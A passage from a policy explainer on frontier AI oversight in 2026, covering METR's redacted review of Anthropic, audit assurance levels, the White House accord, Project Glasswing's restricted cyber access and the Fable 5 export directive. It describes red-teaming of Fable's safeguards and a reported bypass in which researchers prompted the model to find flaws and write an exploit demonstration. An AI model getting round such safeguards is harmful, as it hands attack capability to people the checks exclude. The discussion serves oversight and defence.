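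METR's terms limited the damage by letting it share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had lacked these rights, readers would probably have assumed that the benchmark index was the whole case.

However, METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Readers have to accept one outside team's interpretation of evidence that a second team might have read differently. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic could more simply show the same material to another evaluator on the same terms, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat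 remeasured the same chimneys.

It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. A finding of rapid acceleration would make the danger look closer, but it might also impress investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team just confirmed its own beliefs.

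### Two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but was more critical of how the company had described its own pace.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR could also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the company exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a pace 1.97 times as fast. It thought that describing the pace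 as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

As measurements, 1.97 and 2 are practically the same. But Anthropic's threshold is two, so the choice of words placed the company below a threshold that its own staff thought it might have crossed. Readers of the public version could not have noticed this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review but let this criticism appear, which a company trying to silence its evaluator would probably not have done. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

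### The auditing proposal of January 2026

METR examined one question at one company, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer as a whole, including the AI systems that only its staff use. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as dependence on AI. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

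| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of particular systems, with heavy reliance on information from the company; this is the best of current practice | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
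| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor at Larkfield might test Heron and accept the company's description of its own hacking test. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to read the test records, interview the engineers and find the token limit. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that Larkfield had hidden a second set of results. METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into one level, because METR had far more access than a normal model test involves but covered much less than a company-wide audit would.

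The independence rules address the conflict more directly. Auditors and developers would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between the industry and auditing would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence its conclusions. Its board would get the full report even if the public saw a redacted one.

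These rules would help, but some of them resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat. The experiment there changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An appendix discusses the risks of having the audited company pay, and other payment models. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality and to publish the results, and they propose an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

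An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Under the proposal, each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer held. For example, if Larkfield gave Heron new tools a week after the audit, the finding on hacking would no longer count until somebody rechecked it.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

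Eight months after this proposal, the White House persuaded six companies to accept outside auditors. President Trump hosted industry leaders on 29 September 2026 and published what he called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Duball sees the accord as a sign that the United States will keep relying on self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

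Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the four steps as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. On 3 December, the signatories agreed on their first deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) gives these deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and names SpaceX where the earlier lists have xAI.

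| Step | What each company has agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal monitoring | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent audit | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

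The accord, like the auditing proposal, usefully looks beyond the individual model to the company's controls and board. An auditor who checked whether the monitoring team could stop a dangerous training run, and whether the board committee heard about problems, would be doing much of what Brundage and colleagues propose.

But each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. None of the five dated commitments covers the auditor's fee, access, qualifications or right to publish. Stan points out that they also set no date by which the auditor must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for either a brief AAL-1 check of a single model or a year-long examination of the whole organisation.

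The deadline may make the terms more or less favourable to independent evaluation. Six companies had four weeks to hire from a small group of specialists, so a well-known evaluator could insist on the right to publish. But a company in a hurry could also turn to a large audit or consulting firm that knows less about frontier models. If that firm hopes to win other work from the developer, it stands to lose more than its audit fee by writing an unfavourable report. The disclosure rule in the January proposal would at least reveal that financial interest.

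Progress since the signing has been mostly administrative. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced its work with METR that month, describing it as a pledge to use "auditors or evaluators". On that reading, a team like METR's might satisfy the third step without auditing the whole company. The December meeting included Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The White House published the dates that evening, but the pledges remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding".

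Supporters see the joint commitment as the beginnings of an industry standard. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways, although it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and would probably gain from a rule that required accreditation. The question is still a good one, because Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and repeat measurements were needed to show how many of their reports were false.

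## How developers choose early users

Some organisations get a model early to test it, and others get it early to benefit from it. The American and British institutes, for example, tested early versions of the classifiers that screen requests to Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic, government red teams looked for ways past these classifiers before and after the company deployed them. A bank that uses a new model to find flaws in its own software does not have a tester's duty to report. It gets safer systems, possibly before its competitors do. If a developer chooses its testers badly, they may miss a danger, and a bad choice of early users may leave the people who most need protection waiting for it.

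A developer can widen access in stages, starting with its own staff, then organisations it selects, then applicants who pass its checks, and finally the public. Each stage gives the developer time to watch how people use the model and improve its safeguards. Larkfield, the invented developer, gave Heron to twelve organisations it chose and then released it straight to the public, so nobody could apply for early access.

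### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It had concluded that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners. Nine were technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

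Anthropic expected the partners to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, and to share what they learned with one another when possible. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

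The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 400 of them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

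IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* uses the term "differential access" for giving some users a capability before others. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Anthropic's launch partners, and Anthropic later acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications had not been well represented. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

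On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

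Choosing partners by the number of people at risk favours suppliers, which makes sense because a company whose software runs in a thousand hospitals can protect all of them with one patch. A regional hospital would not qualify on its own, though, and would still have to install the patch.

### One model under two names

A week later Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, was for Glasswing partners. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In April the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that a public version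 had followed in less than three months.

After a US export order interrupted access to both models in June, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. In August, it also widened access by letting security products run the model in the background. Customers of these products might receive a suggested patch but could not ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than giving customers direct access.

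Security professionals have been able to apply for direct access since 6 October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers. Before then, only some vetted American organisations could use the newer Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the changes. Existing Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

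| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Most users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
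| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays | None |
| Who reviews the application | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls, including staff background checks for the upper two tiers. Red Team applicants also have to prove their experience. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic normally retains participants' data to check for misuse.

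Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The programme's rules describe no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Both start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but only Mythos 5.2 requires approval. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged requests about cybersecurity usually still go to Opus 4.8, while those about biology go to Opus 5. Life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

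### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations before Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants. By June it was offering those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, so they could look for flaws, study malware and work out how attacks had been carried out. OpenAI says the programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

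Members have to identify themselves and explain their professional need. For individuals, this includes a government ID check and bank-style "know your customer" checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which makes a stolen password much harder to use. Members without one return to ordinary access. SecurityBrief adds that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

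These checks establish who a person is, but a verified professional can still misuse the model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks will not prevent all misuse, and OpenAI also relies on other safeguards. Members who have trouble with their access can check their eligibility online and then contact OpenAI's support staff. This may fix an account error, but it does not provide an independent review of a refusal.

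### The argument for a head start

The case for giving chosen defenders a head start has four premises: the capability is new, attackers lack it, the defenders can repair their software in time, and access will not leak.

The evidence that the capability was new is strong for developing exploits, which are ways of using a flaw to break in or cause damage, but not for finding the flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

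Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for extensive searches at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited open-source program, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The program's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

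Defenders may have gained more from the model's accuracy. Epoch AI thinks Mythos raises fewer false alarms and rates the severity of flaws more accurately, which saves staff time. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The seven-month lead is therefore a better reason to keep Mythos from attackers than to think defenders needed it to start.

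Whether attackers lacked the capability depends on which attackers and when. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI later found that some comparisons with the standard GPT-5.5 had used an early version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI also restricted access to its cyber model, so a rival's success did not immediately give criminals the capability. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

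Attackers do not need the best model, however. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. A hospital that has not installed last year's patches is exposed to such attacks even if Mythos never leaks.

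The premise that defenders can make repairs in time has the weakest support. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a broader count of 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reported flaws. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down.

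Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If one of Larkfield's twelve early users found a flaw in open-source software five days after receiving Heron, a patch at that pace would arrive on day 19, five days after Heron's general release. Everyone who uses the software would still have to install the patch.

Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning and fixing software, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Opus 4.7. Still, according to a joint industry report quoted by CyberScoop, organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

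Access is harder to contain as the number of partners grows, even if each one is careful. If each partner independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40% with 50 partners (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 87% with 200. Short-lived credentials, monitoring and limits on users can lower the risk. The British report shows that people resell access to AI models, but not that anyone has resold access to Mythos.

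Restricted capabilities could also leak through Fable because it is the same model that approved users get. Someone who defeated its cyber safeguards would gain much of what Anthropic reserves for those users. Before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a reliable way around the safeguards, and found none. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak and aims to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it can detect them before they are widely used.

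A head start is therefore most useful to companies that control their own software and can fix it quickly. It is much less useful to organisations that depend on volunteers or have to wait for a supplier, and these organisations often have the fewest security staff.

### Complaints from those left out

Foreign governments wanted Mythos partly to learn what they would face once attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said in June that it intended to expand much further abroad, but its next model, Mythos 5.1, went only to American organisations at first. The October programme does not require applicants to be American, but the US government helps review applications for the programme's highest tier.

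Independent researchers complained that they could not check Anthropic's claims. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one sceptic who suspected hype because outsiders could not evaluate the model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic replied that publishing unpatched flaws would endanger the software's users. This is a good reason to delay releasing the technical details, but a weaker one for keeping qualified sceptics from trying the model.

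Individual researchers can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos, but the tier for writing exploits and carrying out authorised test attacks is still open only to organisations. Anthropic deliberately made Fable's safeguards cautious, and Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, told Axios that the safeguards might divert some legitimate security work to a weaker model. A researcher without approval may therefore get less help than a criminal with an unfiltered open model.

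Smaller banks, hospitals and software firms were the least likely to be chosen in April. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then about 200 organisations had been invited, or one in a thousand if 200,000 needed them.

The company has responded by offering help that does not require an invitation to Glasswing. In August it opened Mythos-powered scans to business customers and announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October it added free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. For a small utility with no security team, an engineer may be more useful than access to the model. But a free scan can give a volunteer maintainer another list of flaws to fix, so its value depends on how much help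 comes with it.

### Commercial advantage and review

Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access helped them learn how to use Mythos before most of their competitors. Axios observes that success in cybersecurity used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, and now depends on access to models too. Even joining the lower-risk part of Anthropic's programme was worth publicising. In August, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the security company ArmorCode had been accepted.

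Firms need separate approval for each service or product that uses Mythos for paying customers. An approved firm can have its staff use the model for clients, or build a defensive product that doesn't let customers instruct the model directly. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that give customers direct control. These limits reduce the risk of misuse, but they also let Anthropic decide which security firms can sell work based on its strongest model.

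Anthropic has a commercial interest in who gets early access. Early users can become paying customers, and Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, may compete with an applicant's product. Axios writes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals. A rejected firm therefore has reason to want someone else to review the decision, although this does not show that either company has turned down a competitor to protect its own sales.

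The US government is the main outside reviewer. It works with Anthropic on applications for Specialized Access and approves trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. Officials are well placed to notice security risks in applicants, but judging whether a developer has treated competing firms fairly is a different task. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually run large security projects like it. Such a body could also hear appeals, starting with those from applicants whose products compete with the developer's.

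## Who can stop a release

Suppose Quill, the invented evaluator, tells Larkfield on 20 May that Heron solves 55% of the hacking tasks, above the company's 50% threshold. The release is due on 1 June. Quill can advise Larkfield to wait, but it has no legal power to make Larkfield publish the result, correct the fault, delay the release or cancel it. Few other bodies have those powers.

### Five powers and their holders

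| Power over a developer | Who holds it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| To advise | Anyone with a result, including private evaluators, UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre |
| To require publication | California, and New York from January 2027, for the developer's own account of its tests |
| To require a correction | The European Commission |
| To delay | The European Commission; China's internet regulator, for services that must register; in practice the US Commerce Department, through export controls |
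| To forbid | The European Commission, within the EU; China's regulator, for the same services; the Commerce Department, for foreign nationals and on a disputed reading of the law |

A developer can stop the release of its own model, and in the United States it is usually the only one that can. Executive Order 14409 states that it gives the government no power to license releases, so a bad score in the government's own review does not block a release.

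The powers lower in the table do more damage when they are based on wrong evidence, so it makes sense to demand more proof before using them. Publishing a mistaken score embarrasses a company and invites others to check it, while forbidding a release takes a product away from everyone. In June 2026 the US government used the strongest of these powers on evidence it did not publish.

### The Fable 5 directive

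Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

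The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that one narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem.

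The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, says the officials who heard about this had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, one part of the government stopped a model that another part had cleared.

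Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same things. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, and officials never published a competing result.

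### The legal grounds

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. Those letters concern particular buyers, but a licence requirement for every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

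Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

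The weak point is whether remote use of Fable counts as an "export". Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive the model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict foreigners regardless of country.

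No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, which represented the company. The Commerce Department could therefore make the same argument again.

### How the order ended

Within two days of the directive, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On 18 June a congressional letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), questioned what the new use of export law would mean for the rest of the AI industry. Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day.

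On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it let listed partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, for organisations the government trusted, while the public version stayed offline.

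Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and it restored Fable the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Lutnick confirmed the decision on X, saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

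Anthropic also made wider commitments. It said it would give designated officials earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff would work alongside government testers, and it would quickly report significant ways around its safeguards and reserve computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but a letter about exports had led to a delay, a correction and promises about future releases.

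OpenAI complied without such a letter. DW reported that the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to Mayer Brown, an unnamed developer announced on 26 June that it was releasing new models first to a small group at the government's request. After what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, a developer had good reason to agree.

### Blocking a model without a testing law

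The directive showed that the US government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, without a law on AI testing. If Fable had really given thousands of criminals a new way to attack hospitals, that speed would have been valuable.

Officials did not have to run a test, name a threshold, publish their reasons or say when the order would end. Export law is also a poor fit for the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a German hospital's security team could not. And no letter to Anthropic could affect Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model that could find the same flaws.

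The secrecy also left the government open to a charge of favouritism. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Sexton asks whether officials would have sent the same order to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 model had similar abilities. No public evidence shows that Lutnick was punishing Anthropic, but the department could not easily disprove it without publishing its reasons.

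Commerce could avoid some of these problems under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control that applies to every developer. According to Just Security, the government may have no tool except more private letters unless it considers broader safety rules.

Anthropic wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases. On the day it shut Fable down, it repeated that the government should have this power and that the process should be transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale rates a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's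 comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these. If the government had agreed to such a scale in advance, it would at least have had to explain why it acted despite a low score.

### The federal proposals

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the proposals below is law.

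Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June, eight days before the Fable directive, and introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan listed that bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a year earlier. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles without bill text on 7 October. Politico published Anthropic's own draft nine days later, and The Next Web reported that the company would revise it after safety advocates complained.

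| Proposal | Who sets the rules and who evaluates | Are evaluators licensed? | Who can block a model, and on what proof | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum rules; private evaluators assess the largest developers | Yes | The Commerce Secretary, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | States could not add duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
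| Great American AI Act draft | Developers publish safety frameworks; private evaluators audit them | Yes, by CAISI | The draft requires nobody to decide whether a model may launch | Freezes state laws on AI development for three years |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department designs and runs a testing programme | No | Deployment is illegal unless the developer takes part; the bill sets no pass mark | No override |
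| Cantwell's framework | NIST writes standards; government and third parties test; independent auditors check compliance | Not specified | Undecided; an aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties | Not specified |
| Anthropic's October draft | Outside evaluators assess developers | No | The government, after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws; Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause |

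Most of these proposals would let a model launch unless somebody stops it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to setting a condition for launch, but a developer would meet it by taking part in the evaluation, and a bad result would not automatically keep the model off the market.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use almost the same test for blocking a model, but they differ on whether officials must convince a judge first. Anthropic's draft would require this, so Fable would have stayed online in June until a judge agreed to block it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model first and defend the order afterwards. People could die during the wait for a judge if the danger is real, but the company and its customers would lose weeks of access if officials acted first and were wrong.

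The FRONTIER Act would limit orders to stop a release. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and that the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

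The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) loosely defines its central test, an imminent catastrophic risk, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risks include a foreseeable and material risk of a cyberattack that does at least as much harm as California's law specifies. A lawyer could therefore argue that the risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if no attack is close. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary but can overrule them.

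The sponsors' summary describes these orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out some restrictions like the one in June. But Lutnick's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary might argue that export law still applies on that separate ground.

State law is the other main dispute. The Great American AI Act draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed evaluator, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill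 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) noted that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

The FRONTIER Act would override less state law, targeting frontier-safety laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. It would keep state laws that apply to everyone, protect minors or govern how people use AI. It would also add outside audits, which the California and New York laws lack, and let state attorneys general enforce parts of the federal law. But if the federal rules proved weak, states could no longer try stronger ones.

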